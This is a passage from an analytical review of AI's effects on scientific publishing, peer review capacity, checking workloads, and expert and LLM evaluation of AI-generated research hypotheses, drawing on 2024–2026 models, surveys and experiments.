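This is the simplest form of the threshold condition. Bichler and Gopal also give a stricter version that counts excess polish as a social cost. Suppose ρ is 0.1. When κ is 1, the threshold is 10, so reviewers can give good writing a lot of weight without doing harm. If AI lowers κ to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.5. Reviewers who give presentation 0.6 times as much weight as substance were harmless before, but now they draw authors away from substantive work.

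The argument assumes that presentation still takes some of the author's time. If AI can polish a paper without taking any of that time, ρ falls to zero and polish no longer crowds out substance. Faster coding and data analysis also counteract the crowding out by making substantive work easier.

Bichler and Gopal show that reviewers may still have reason to reward polish once everyone has it. Among genuine papers, able authors produce more of both substance and polish, so polish remains a useful clue. In their model, the weight reviewers should give polish can even rise as it becomes cheaper to produce. Polish starts to count against a paper only when weak papers are both better polished than genuine ones and common enough. A journal that committed to ignoring presentation would choose papers somewhat less accurately. Bichler and Gopal find only a narrow range of costs in which reviewers who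 adjust the weight they give polish would make the journal worse than the platform.

**The tipping point.** The certificate can also lose value because reviewers accept weak papers by mistake. These include both flawed papers and technically correct ones that add almost nothing. Bichler and Gopal define the journal's credibility as

genuine papers / (genuine papers + ψ × weak papers),

where both numbers refer to papers that reach reviewers, and ψ is how often reviewers accept a weak paper relative to a genuine one. With 100 genuine papers, 40 weak ones and a ψ of 0.5, credibility is 83%. If half of the genuine authors leave, it falls to 71%, which gives the others a reason to leave too.

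The next table rescales Bichler and Gopal's numerical example to 100 potential genuine authors and a journal that can handle 150 papers per period. Reviewers in the example accept weak papers as often as genuine ones, which is the worst case.

| Weak papers reaching reviewers | Genuine authors who submit if the journal stays credible | Genuine authors needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | about 1 |
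| 40 | 73 | about 7 |
| About 68 | 29 | about 29 |
| More than 68 | 0 | No number is enough |

Participation first declines gradually and then drops from 29 authors to none. Reducing the number of weak papers afterwards would make a credible journal possible again, but it would not bring the authors back, because no author gains by returning alone. If reviewers never accepted weak papers, the journal would suffer delays but would not get stuck without authors.

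Collapse is possible in the model but not inevitable. In another example, cheap generation never brings in more than 20 weak papers per 100 potential genuine authors, and the journal survives however cheap papers become. The analysis also leaves out competition between journals, although authors who abandon one journal might move to another.

A journal might try to protect its credibility by rejecting every paper its reviewers have no time to read. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, points out that this sends good papers back into the uncertified pool. This can make the journal's certification less valuable, even if fewer bad papers are certified, because its value depends on how much better certified papers are than the rest.

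In Fourie's main example, expert reviewers read a quarter of the papers and make no mistakes. An AI screen could review the rest, passing 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Suppose half of all papers are good. If the journal rejects the papers that experts don't read, every certified paper is good, but so are 43% of the uncertified ones, a gap of 57 percentage points. If it uses the screen, 84% of certified papers and 18% of uncertified papers are good, a gap of 66 points. Rejecting the unread papers produces the larger gap, and so the more valuable certificate, only when fewer than 41% of papers are good.

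A flood of weak papers would strengthen the case for rejecting papers without reading them. The case can also be stronger because authors may have the same screening tool. If the flaws it detects are easy enough to fix, all papers pass, and passing doesn't indicate quality.

### When AI checks shorten review

AI can give reviewers more time by doing routine checks and by removing flawed papers before reviewers see them. Bichler and Gopal model when this makes review faster. Papers in their model wait in a single queue, and the average time in review is 1 divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of papers reviewers can handle in a given period minus the number that reach them. Review gets faster only if AI frees more capacity than the additional papers reaching reviewers use up.

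Suppose reviewers can handle 120 papers a month and receive 100, leaving room for 20 more. AI checks then cut the time each paper takes by 10%, which raises capacity to about 133, and catch 5 flawed papers before they reach reviewers. Together, these changes free capacity for about 18 papers. But if the number of papers that pass the checks rises by 25, reviewers receive 120 and have room for only about 13 more, so review takes 1.5 times as long as it did before the checks.

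If the additional papers are correct but trivial, a check for errors cannot remove them. A journal would need a tool that judges significance, and such a tool may reject unusual but important work. A better error check can also shorten the queue by discouraging people from submitting flawed papers, so counting only the papers it catches understates its value.

This condition is a matter of accounting and holds whatever the quality of the AI. Bichler and Gopal used the proof assistant Lean to check its algebra and parts of the threshold and tipping results, but their results on how reviewers adapt rely on written proofs. Both kinds of proof establish that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but only data can show whether journals resemble the models.

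### Data that could separate the models

The models disagree about what would happen if papers became cheaper but reviewers received no more of them than before.

| Model | Would cheaper papers still do harm? | Data that would test the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bergstrom and Gross | No, because reviewers would be as accurate as before | Independent reviews of the same papers under light and heavy workloads; authors' private rankings of their own papers |
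| Achim | Yes, if more scope became a weaker sign of quality | Whether scope predicts later replication less well than it used to; whether reviewers offer less time when the average paper gets weaker |
| Bichler and Gopal | Yes, if authors put more work into polish or weak papers replaced genuine ones | Reviews of versions of a paper that differ only in polish; whether genuine authors return after weak submissions fall |

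Bichler and Gopal analyzed 150,634 reviews of submissions to ICLR 2024 through 2026, where reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. In 2024 and 2025, a reviewer who scored a paper's presentation one point higher than another reviewer did tended to rate the paper about 0.2 standard deviations higher overall, after accounting for the other scores. This association was about 40% as strong as the one for contribution.

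These figures cannot show whether reviewers exceed the threshold. The same person gives all the scores, so a good overall impression may raise every one of them. Clear writing may also deserve credit because it helps readers judge the evidence. The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Feld, Lines and Ross, in which economists rated working papers higher after language editing. A better test would change only the polish, have independent experts confirm that the claims and evidence are unchanged, and measure what authors give up when they spend more time on presentation.

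The tipping point would be harder to test because researchers would have to follow journals through a rise and later fall in weak submissions. Bichler and Gopal suggest studying policies that change how many papers people submit, such as the cap that the preprint server arXiv introduced in October 2026. If a journal's strongest authors still stayed away after weak submissions fell, that would fit the model, but those authors might also have found a better journal in the meantime.

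## Surveys of scientists and records of submissions and reviewing

If checking has become the limiting step in science, scientists should notice it in their work and publishers should see it in their records. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, the fullest survey so far and the source of the backlog figures Gamble discussed, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. They also analyzed about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini models and listed 2,690 AI models for particular scientific tasks. Their evidence on bottlenecks comes mainly from the survey, since chat records cannot show what happens at a laboratory bench.

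### What the scientists reported

About 47% of the scientists used AI every day and another 31% used it every week, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study. The table shows their answers on bottlenecks and checking, some of which also appear in Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

| Answer | Share | Who answered |
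|---|---|---|
| My main bottleneck has moved downstream in the past two years | 44% | All |
| My backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% | All |
| My backlog has shrunk | About 25% | All |
| Physical experiments and data collection are my main constraint | 24% | All (30% in physical sciences and engineering) |
| AI saves me time | Nearly 75% | All |
| I spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output | 89% | Those who save time |
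| I spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output | 46% | Those who save time |

The share of scientists with a growing backlog was 16 percentage points larger than the share with a shrinking one, and in a random sample of this size, chance would rarely move that gap by more than about 6 points. About a third reported neither. Fewer than half said that their bottleneck had moved downstream, meaning toward later stages of research such as experiments. Experiments and data collection were the most common constraint, but only about a quarter of the scientists named them.

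The backlog figures count scientists, not hypotheses, so the total number of untested hypotheses could fall even if more scientists' backlogs grew than shrank. If 41 scientists each added two untested hypotheses and 25 others each cleared four, the total would fall by 18. The scientists compared their backlogs with those of three years earlier, and AI was not the only thing that had changed. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses a technician or a grant. In a separate survey described in Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, only 33% of researchers expected funding in their field to increase soon.

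More than 80% of the scientists also told Codreanu and colleagues that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years, and nearly 90% expected it to keep rising. So many would be unlikely to report growth if most laboratories could not test any more than before, unless they were thinking more of papers and analyses than of confirmed findings.

### The hours that go into checking

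In Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists who reported a net time saving put it at 6.9 hours a week on average. If everyone else broke even, the average for the whole sample would be about 5 hours.

A quarter of the average time saved is 1.7 hours a week. If every scientist who saves time saved the average amount, 46% of them would spend more than 1.7 hours a week checking AI output, and another 43% would spend between 0.7 and 1.7 hours. Even if everyone were at the bottom of their bracket, the average would be 1.1 hours a week. In a department where 75 scientists save time, that makes about 80 hours of checking a week, or two full-time jobs, against roughly 520 hours saved.

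The true figure is probably higher, because the top bracket has no upper limit. If scientists in that bracket spent half their saving on checks, and the others were at the midpoint of their brackets, the average would be about 2.1 hours. The word "net" is also ambiguous. Scientists who had already subtracted their checking time before answering save the full 6.9 hours, and the others save less. On either reading, most of them save time overall by their own estimates.

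They also put some of the saved time into testing. DeepTech reports that about a fifth of it, or 1.4 of the 6.9 hours, went to running experiments and collecting data, nearly 30% to expanding research output and another fifth to more difficult problems. In many fields, scientists already spent nearly 8 hours a week on experiments and data collection, so the extra time would be an increase of about a sixth. A scientist whose supply of ideas grew faster than that could still fall behind in testing them. If instruments or samples are the constraint, the extra hours may not help at all.

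"Checking" may mean reading a proof or some code for a mathematician or computer scientist, but running an experiment for a biologist. Gamble reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. Some of those hours may therefore count both as checking the AI and as validating a hypothesis, so adding the two together risks counting them twice.

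Chat records offer a partial comparison with these self-reports. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when a task needed more expertise. However, a follow-up may not be a check, and the chats don't record many of the checks scientists do elsewhere, such as running the code or opening a cited paper. OpenAI employs or pays all three authors.

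### Limits of the survey

Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. In the 2026 sample, 93% of the scientists used AI at least sometimes, whereas 58% of researchers in Elsevier's 2025 survey had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier. A year of fast adoption and the focus on two rich countries could explain much of the difference, but so could an overrepresentation of AI enthusiasts. Enthusiasts would probably report larger savings, and perhaps larger backlogs too, since they generate more ideas with AI.

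Most of the survey's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which build the systems in question. A seller would not be expected to invent a finding that users spend hours checking AI output. But two months before the study came out, Google DeepMind had argued in *Conjecture Machines* that testing was becoming the bottleneck, so the survey comes from a company that had already taken a position on the question. An independent team could test the finding better by asking the same questions of scientists drawn at random from lists of published authors.

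The largest gap is the quality of the hypotheses, which Codreanu told Gamble the study did not examine. Codreanu suspected that most of the queued ideas were plausible enough to investigate, but few plausible ideas may prove correct. A growing backlog could therefore mean that laboratories are missing many discoveries, or that they are sensibly ignoring weak ideas.

Backlogs could also understate the problem if scientists avoid questions that are hard to test, because a backlog doesn't include questions that nobody takes up. Nearly half of those surveyed said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects with plenty of data and clear standards for judging the result. Fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to try risky projects, although more than 60% said it had broadened their research.

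### Growth in submissions

Publishers' records do not depend on memory. Achim collects annual figures from two large publishers and from arXiv, the preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

| Organisation | Submissions in 2024 | Submissions in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | More than 4.2 million | About 20% |
| Springer Nature | Less than 2.4 million (implied) | 3.1 million | More than 30% |
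| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14.3% |

For comparison, Achim cites an estimate by Larsen and von Ins that the number of scientific publications grew by about 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. A quantity growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, while one growing at 20% doubles in less than four.

The rise on arXiv has since become steeper. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026. That is 1.7 times the monthly average for 2025 and almost twice the average for 2024. Ordinary seasonal variation is unlikely to explain a jump of this size. On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026) discusses this limit alongside similar pressure at the research repository Figshare.

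Growth is sharper at some journals than in these totals. Belshaw (2026) reports in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* that the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expected more than 2,000 submissions in 2026. Lemire (2026), who edits an established journal, argues in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that a finished manuscript no longer shows that anyone put much effort into it. Writing a paper used to take so much work that a highly productive professor might finish five solid manuscripts a year.

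The publishers' figures do not directly measure the amount of new research, because a manuscript that one journal rejects and another receives can count twice. If the average number of journals to which authors send each paper rises from 2 to 2.4, submissions rise by 20% even if the number of papers stays the same. A publisher's submissions can also grow because it launches or buys journals or attracts authors from other publishers. The arXiv count is less affected by these problems, because authors normally post a paper there once and update it under the same entry. But it covers only some fields, and part of its growth could come from researchers who previously did not post preprints.

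A resubmission can take reviewers as much work as a new paper. Submission totals therefore measure the burden on journals better than they measure the amount of research, although the burden also depends on how many papers editors reject before review.

### Reviewers' responses to invitations

Editors are finding it harder to recruit reviewers. Achim cites data from the publishing-technology company Silverchair, which cover eight years of a major submission system. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. In the same data, the number of invitations more than doubled.

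The total number of accepted review invitations probably rose a little between 2018 and 2024, even though the acceptance rate fell by about half. Scientists accepted 43 of every 100 invitations in 2018 and 22 of every 100 in 2024, but editors sent more than twice as many invitations in 2024. Exactly twice as many would have produced 44 acceptances for every 43 in 2018.

An individual researcher's acceptance rate can likewise halve without any change in how much they review. Someone who agrees to six reviews a year accepts 43% of invitations if they receive 14, and 22% if they receive 27. Achim points out that acceptance rates describe responses to single requests, while total capacity also depends on the number of people in the reviewer pool.

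The falling acceptance rate does mean more work for editors. In 2018, an editor could expect fewer than three refusals or unanswered invitations before finding two reviewers. By 2024, an editor could expect about seven. If the editor sends invitations one at a time and waits several days for each reply, a paper can wait weeks before anyone reviews it. Sending invitations in batches saves time but further increases their total number.

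Steady reviewing capacity would also fall short if submissions grew. In a hypothetical case where the number of papers needing review in this system rose by 30% while the number of accepted review invitations stayed almost the same, each paper would get about a fifth fewer reviews. To find out whether this is happening, publishers would have to report the number of completed reviews per paper, the number of different people who wrote them and the time they spent. Accepting an invitation doesn't guarantee a review, and a count of acceptances treats one hour of reviewing the same as eight.

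Reviewers were also reluctant before LLMs existed, so AI cannot have started the shortage, though it may have made it worse since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals by Fox and co-authors, in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Künzli and co-authors found a similar decline at two public-health journals.

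### What happens when authors adopt an LLM

Total submissions do not show who uses AI. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi and co-authors (2025) tried to measure AI's effect on individual authors. They collected more than two million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To build a detector, they compared abstracts from before LLMs were common with LLM-generated text. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first paper the detector flagged, and compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of other authors.

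Researchers who adopted LLMs posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over half more on the other two servers. Achim gives the full range as 24 to 89%, depending on field and researcher. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are less likely to have English as their first language, had the largest increases. LLMs remove a real obstacle for these authors, and part of the increase may be sound research that would otherwise have taken longer to publish.

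The comparison does not prove that AI caused the whole increase. A researcher who starts using an LLM when several projects are nearing completion, or after joining a larger group, might have posted more papers anyway. The detector also has more chances to flag prolific authors. And because adoption is dated from an author's first flagged paper, the period after adoption always starts when the author is active. Comparing adopters with similar authors can reduce these problems but cannot rule out unrecorded differences between them.

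Errors in the detector may bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An author who uses an LLM only for code, or who thoroughly rewrites its prose, looks like a non-user. If such authors also become more productive, the measured gap between adopters and others is too small.

Even the largest estimates would not fully explain the recent growth at arXiv, where the count for September 2026 was almost twice the monthly average for 2024. If every author there adopted an LLM and posted a third more papers, the result would be a one-time rise of a third. If every author posted 89% more, the total would still not quite double, and many authors had already adopted LLMs by 2024. The data from Kusumegi and co-authors end in June 2024, before AI research agents were widespread, so newer systems may have larger effects. People who had never posted a paper before may also be contributing.

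**Polish and quality.** The same study found that polished papers written with LLMs are less likely to be published than plainer ones, which Achim cites as evidence of a weakening signal. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), De Vaan, one of the study's co-authors, says that editors and reviewers have more papers to evaluate as a result, including weaker ones "that look really good on the outside."

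However, publication is an imperfect measure of quality. Reviewers who dislike prose that seems machine-made might reject a sound paper, and recent papers have had less time to find a journal. A fairer test would be to rewrite all the papers in the same plain style and have experts judge their methods and evidence. If polished papers written with LLMs still came out worse, the reason would be weaker research rather than the reviewers' taste in prose.

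Losing this signal also has a benefit. Good English was never a direct sign of good science, and editors who relied on it disadvantaged authors writing in a second language. But an editor with hundreds of submissions now has to read further into each one before seeing its weaknesses.

Preprint servers hold papers that authors chose to make public, but a journal also has the manuscripts it rejected and its reviewers' reports. Gartenberg and co-authors (2026) used such records from the management journal *Organization Science* in their editorial *More Versus Better*. They also infer AI use from the text with detection software, which can miss heavily edited AI prose and flag some human writing by mistake. According to SciELO's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI*, the editorial attributes the growing strain on peer review to AI combined with traditional publishing incentives.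 One journal's records cannot separate these two causes, because its authors were already under pressure to publish when they gained access to better AI. Submissions can also rise because the journal has become more popular or because authors have moved from a competitor.

### AI or the pressure to publish?

H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, put the blame mainly on AI in a July 2026 editorial, *AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive*. He argues that careful human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck and that publishers need more staff time to protect the scientific record, although promoters of AI promise less work.

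In the editorial, Thorp also explains why automatic checks have not removed the problem. The Chinese translation that accompanies Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026) includes his description of tools that find false references, plagiarism or altered images. A person must still interpret each report, write to the authors and decide whether to correct or reject the paper. A tool that detects more errors can therefore create more work for the people who deal with them. This is an editor's first-hand account of how the extra work arises, and it fits the rise in submissions, but it does not give the hours or money involved.

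Zhao Bin of Fudan University, who wrote the essay in Huxiu, raises ten objections to the editorial, one of which is its lack of data. Thorp does not report how many more papers *Science* rejects because of AI, how many fraudulent papers got through or how much time AI saves editors at the first screening. Zhao also says that a full account would compare the work of checking with the work AI saves in research itself. In the main objection, Zhao traces the problem to universities, which require students and researchers to publish in order to graduate or keep their jobs. Zhao argues that people fabricated and plagiarized papers long before LLMs, and that AI has made it easier to do what the system already rewarded. Zhao does not measure these effects either.

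Others have reached similar conclusions while responding to different complaints. Bresnahan's *LLMs and the work of science* (2026) points out that paper counts and journal prestige were poor measures of scientific contribution before AI arrived. Belshaw criticizes the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* for aiming remedies at individual authors when the publishing industry and its incentives are also responsible. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* warns that faster tools will not correct bad incentives and could speed up the production of mediocre manuscripts.

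Survey evidence gives this view some support. In Elsevier's survey, 68% of researchers said the pressure to publish had increased in the past two to three years. Aiken and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards for speed and volume make AI attractive whether or not it improves rigor. They cite a survey in which only 22% of US respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Researchers who don't expect this improvement may still use AI if their competitors are publishing more.

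The two explanations are compatible, because incentives can explain why authors use spare time to write more papers, while AI can explain why they are now able to write so many more. Pressure to publish existed for decades while the literature grew by around 5% a year, so a long-standing incentive alone does not account for growth of 20 or 30%, though an increase in that pressure might account for some of it. The shortage of willing reviewers began well before AI could write papers, so its original cause is more likely to be incentives or the number of review requests than AI.

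The best evidence would come from comparing researchers who have the same access to AI but different reasons to publish, such as those at universities that stop counting papers in promotion decisions and those at similar universities that still count them. If submissions leveled off at the first group of universities but kept rising at the second, incentives would be driving much of the growth. If submissions kept rising at both, changing the promotion rules would do little to relieve reviewers.

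## Experiments in which scientists judged or carried out AI-generated ideas

A backlog of untested hypotheses would matter much less if experts could pick out the good ones before testing. To find out whether they can, researchers have asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas or carry them out. In the two main studies, a scientist needed about 15 minutes to rate five hypotheses and about 100 hours to carry out one idea.

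### Authors rate hypotheses based on their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran the larger rating study. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with smaller shares from social science and chemistry. They left out arXiv because LLMs' training data include many of its papers, so a model might remember an author's hypothesis. The study worked like this:

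1. An LLM extracted each preprint's research question, its background and the authors' own hypotheses.
2. Software discarded any question or background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses.
3. Twenty-six LLMs, most of them from 2024 and 2025, read the question and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. Authors received five clearly different AI hypotheses for their own paper. After passing a test on the criteria, they rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it.

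Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 (just under 5%) supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. These 5,259 were similar to the other invited scientists in career length, publications, citations and earlier research involving AI. They may still have had unusual opinions of AI, although the researchers asked for sceptics as well as enthusiasts in the invitation.

Scientists preferred hypotheses that they thought were probably true. When the same scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher. A one-point difference in feasibility or novelty was associated with an increase of only 0.12 or 0.13 points. Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered more probable but less novel. Choosing probable hypotheses is a sensible way to raise the base rate of true hypotheses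 if the scientists' estimates are right, but nobody tested the hypotheses to check the estimates.

Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses. With ratings held equal, the most cited scientists in a field were about 0.16 points less willing than the least cited, and the difference was largest in the social sciences. Senior scientists might have disliked AI, since everyone knew the hypotheses came from it, or they might already have had full research agendas. The data don't show which, because nobody rated similar suggestions from human colleagues.

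### The shortage of null hypotheses

A null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect or relationship is absent. One of the preprints asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings toward the opposing party. The authors predicted that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, reasoning that party loyalties are too stable. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility.

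Human authors rarely proposed a null hypothesis, and LLMs did so even less often. Bao and colleagues found at least one human-proposed null hypothesis in 103 of 10,000 randomly sampled preprints. The model that proposed them most often did so for 33 of the preprints, and three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so for one each. In about 91% of the cases across the whole study where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

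The comparison is not quite even, because authors publish their hypotheses after seeing their results, and some may have predicted no effect because they had already found none. The models' instructions also asked for "publishable" hypotheses, which may have steered them away from predicting no effect, since journals favour positive findings. The models could also have learned this bias from the published literature during training. Training models to follow instructions is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. After such training, two small models predicted no effect far less often, while a third did so slightly more often.

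The gap is less than one percentage point, so closing it would change few of the hypotheses in a laboratory's queue, but it would affect how researchers test them. A study designed to show that an effect is absent has to be large enough to rule out the possibility that it missed the effect. Without such studies, other laboratories may keep testing an idea that does not work.

Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for statements that an effect was absent. The share of abstracts with such statements had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The timing does not show that AI caused the drop. AI editing alone is an unlikely explanation, because when an LLM polished 100,000 older abstracts, the proportion of these statements stayed the same.

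### How AI ideas differ from human ones

A set of ideas can lack variety even if each one looks reasonable. Bao and colleagues measured variety by converting hypotheses into numerical coordinates that place similar meanings close together. Hypotheses from models without reasoning clustered tightly, while those from reasoning models were about as spread out as the human authors'.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) reached a less favourable result with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified a few earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and each proposed a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas started from a need to connect separate methods,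 findings or literatures, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Humans more often replaced one faulty component of a method or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

Chen and colleagues tested two models with reasoning switched on and off, and both produced less varied ideas with it on. In one model, reasoning raised the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71%. This need not contradict Bao and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. For example, ten proposals about ten different proteins are far apart in meaning, but they are all of one type if each combines two existing methods. The task may also have encouraged connecting ideas because it asked for gaps across several papers, although Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other instructions.

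Two other comparisons also found that AI ideas differ from human research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI ideas stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human papers citing the same work did. The average distance was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for the human papers, and the AI ideas were closer in all twelve fields. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used checklists to compare AI ideas with the decisions behind published papers in AI research. The best AI idea for each paper fully met 42% of the items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method.

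This evidence does not show that the AI ideas were worse, because a different method might work just as well and the human ideas in these comparisons had already held up through months of work and revision. But if many laboratories rely on similar models, they may test similar ideas.

### Can LLMs do the rating?

Expert ratings cost less than experiments, but recruiting 5,000 experts is still hard. Bao and colleagues therefore put the same questions to three LLMs, including one that could search the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. At 0.35, a model's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

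The models gave almost every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.67 and 4.36. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that LLMs considered AI-generated research questions highly novel, while experts preferred the questions that authors had actually pursued.

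A high novelty score may even be a bad sign. In *HindSight* (2026), LLMs proposed 200 ideas using only literature from before a cutoff date. Ideas that an LLM judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers (correlation −0.29). However, this test favours predictable ideas, because an original idea that nobody else pursued scores zero.

The same models may judge ideas better when better methods are used. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that a score calculated from a model's internal word probabilities ranked hypotheses better than the model's stated verdicts did. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a system that compares each idea with the ten most relevant earlier papers and uses experts' judgements as examples. The system matched expert labels for 81% of ideas, but it was tested on only 32.

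**Training on expert preferences.** Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings, and it did better than the LLM judges. They paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and the model learned from these pairs to give each hypothesis a score. The scores work like the Elo ratings in Co-Scientist's tournament, except that scientists choose the winners. They also adjusted the training so that larger differences in ratings counted for more.

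On pairs outside its training data, the version for biology chose the scientist's preferred hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. LLM judges that compared the pairs directly chose it 53 to 61% of the time across the three measures, and their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question or swapped the order.

Bao and colleagues point out that independent conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time. However, those reviewers were judging finished papers, and the trained model also received each scientist's own hypotheses as a guide to that person's views. Scientists consider ideas like their own more probable, so the model could score well partly by detecting this similarity.

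A model that predicts experts' preferences well may still be poor at finding true hypotheses. Suppose an expert picks the true hypothesis from a pair 60% of the time, and a model agrees with the expert 70% of the time, whether or not the expert is right. The model picks the true hypothesis in only 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With perfect agreement, it would reach 60% and repeat all of the expert's mistakes.

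### The same ideas before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, to write one idea each for a new way of prompting LLMs. An AI agent built on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. An LLM rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin, and 79 experts reviewed them. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility was not conclusive.

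The agent had a large advantage in how many ideas it could choose from. Each person had ten days to produce a single idea, while the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and entered those that an LLM ranked highest. About 200 of the 4,000 (5%) remained after near-duplicates were removed. Choosing among them was difficult. When one of the researchers picked 49 AI ideas by hand, only 17 were among the 49 that the LLM's ranking had selected.

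To find out whether the reviewers' judgements held up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas, assigned at random within the researcher's preferred topics. Of the ideas, 24 came from the AI agent and 19 from people. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

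| Measure | AI ideas: before → after | Change | Human ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas scored higher at first and lower at the end, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

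Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that its method would work. Once they had results, they could see that it barely beat a simpler method, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison. Some AI proposals also contained impractical plans. One called for a dataset that did not exist, and six relied on human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

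The first round of scores was also little help in ranking ideas of the same origin. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These estimates are very uncertain. With only 24 AI ideas, their true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so reviewers may have had a modest ability to spot the better ones.

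The experiment covered only one kind of AI research, and the model that generated the ideas is now about two and a half years old. A newer model might propose ideas that hold up better. It might also write more persuasive proposals, which would make the first round of scores even less reliable.

### Testing the low-ranked ideas too

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on natural language processing, propose small follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank their proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank. Three AI auditors examined the results, and separate AI judges checked the proposals against earlier work. By their combined verdicts, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new.

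The models were better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first experiment the model had written down. LLMs judged the value of the results, so their biases may affect these figures too.

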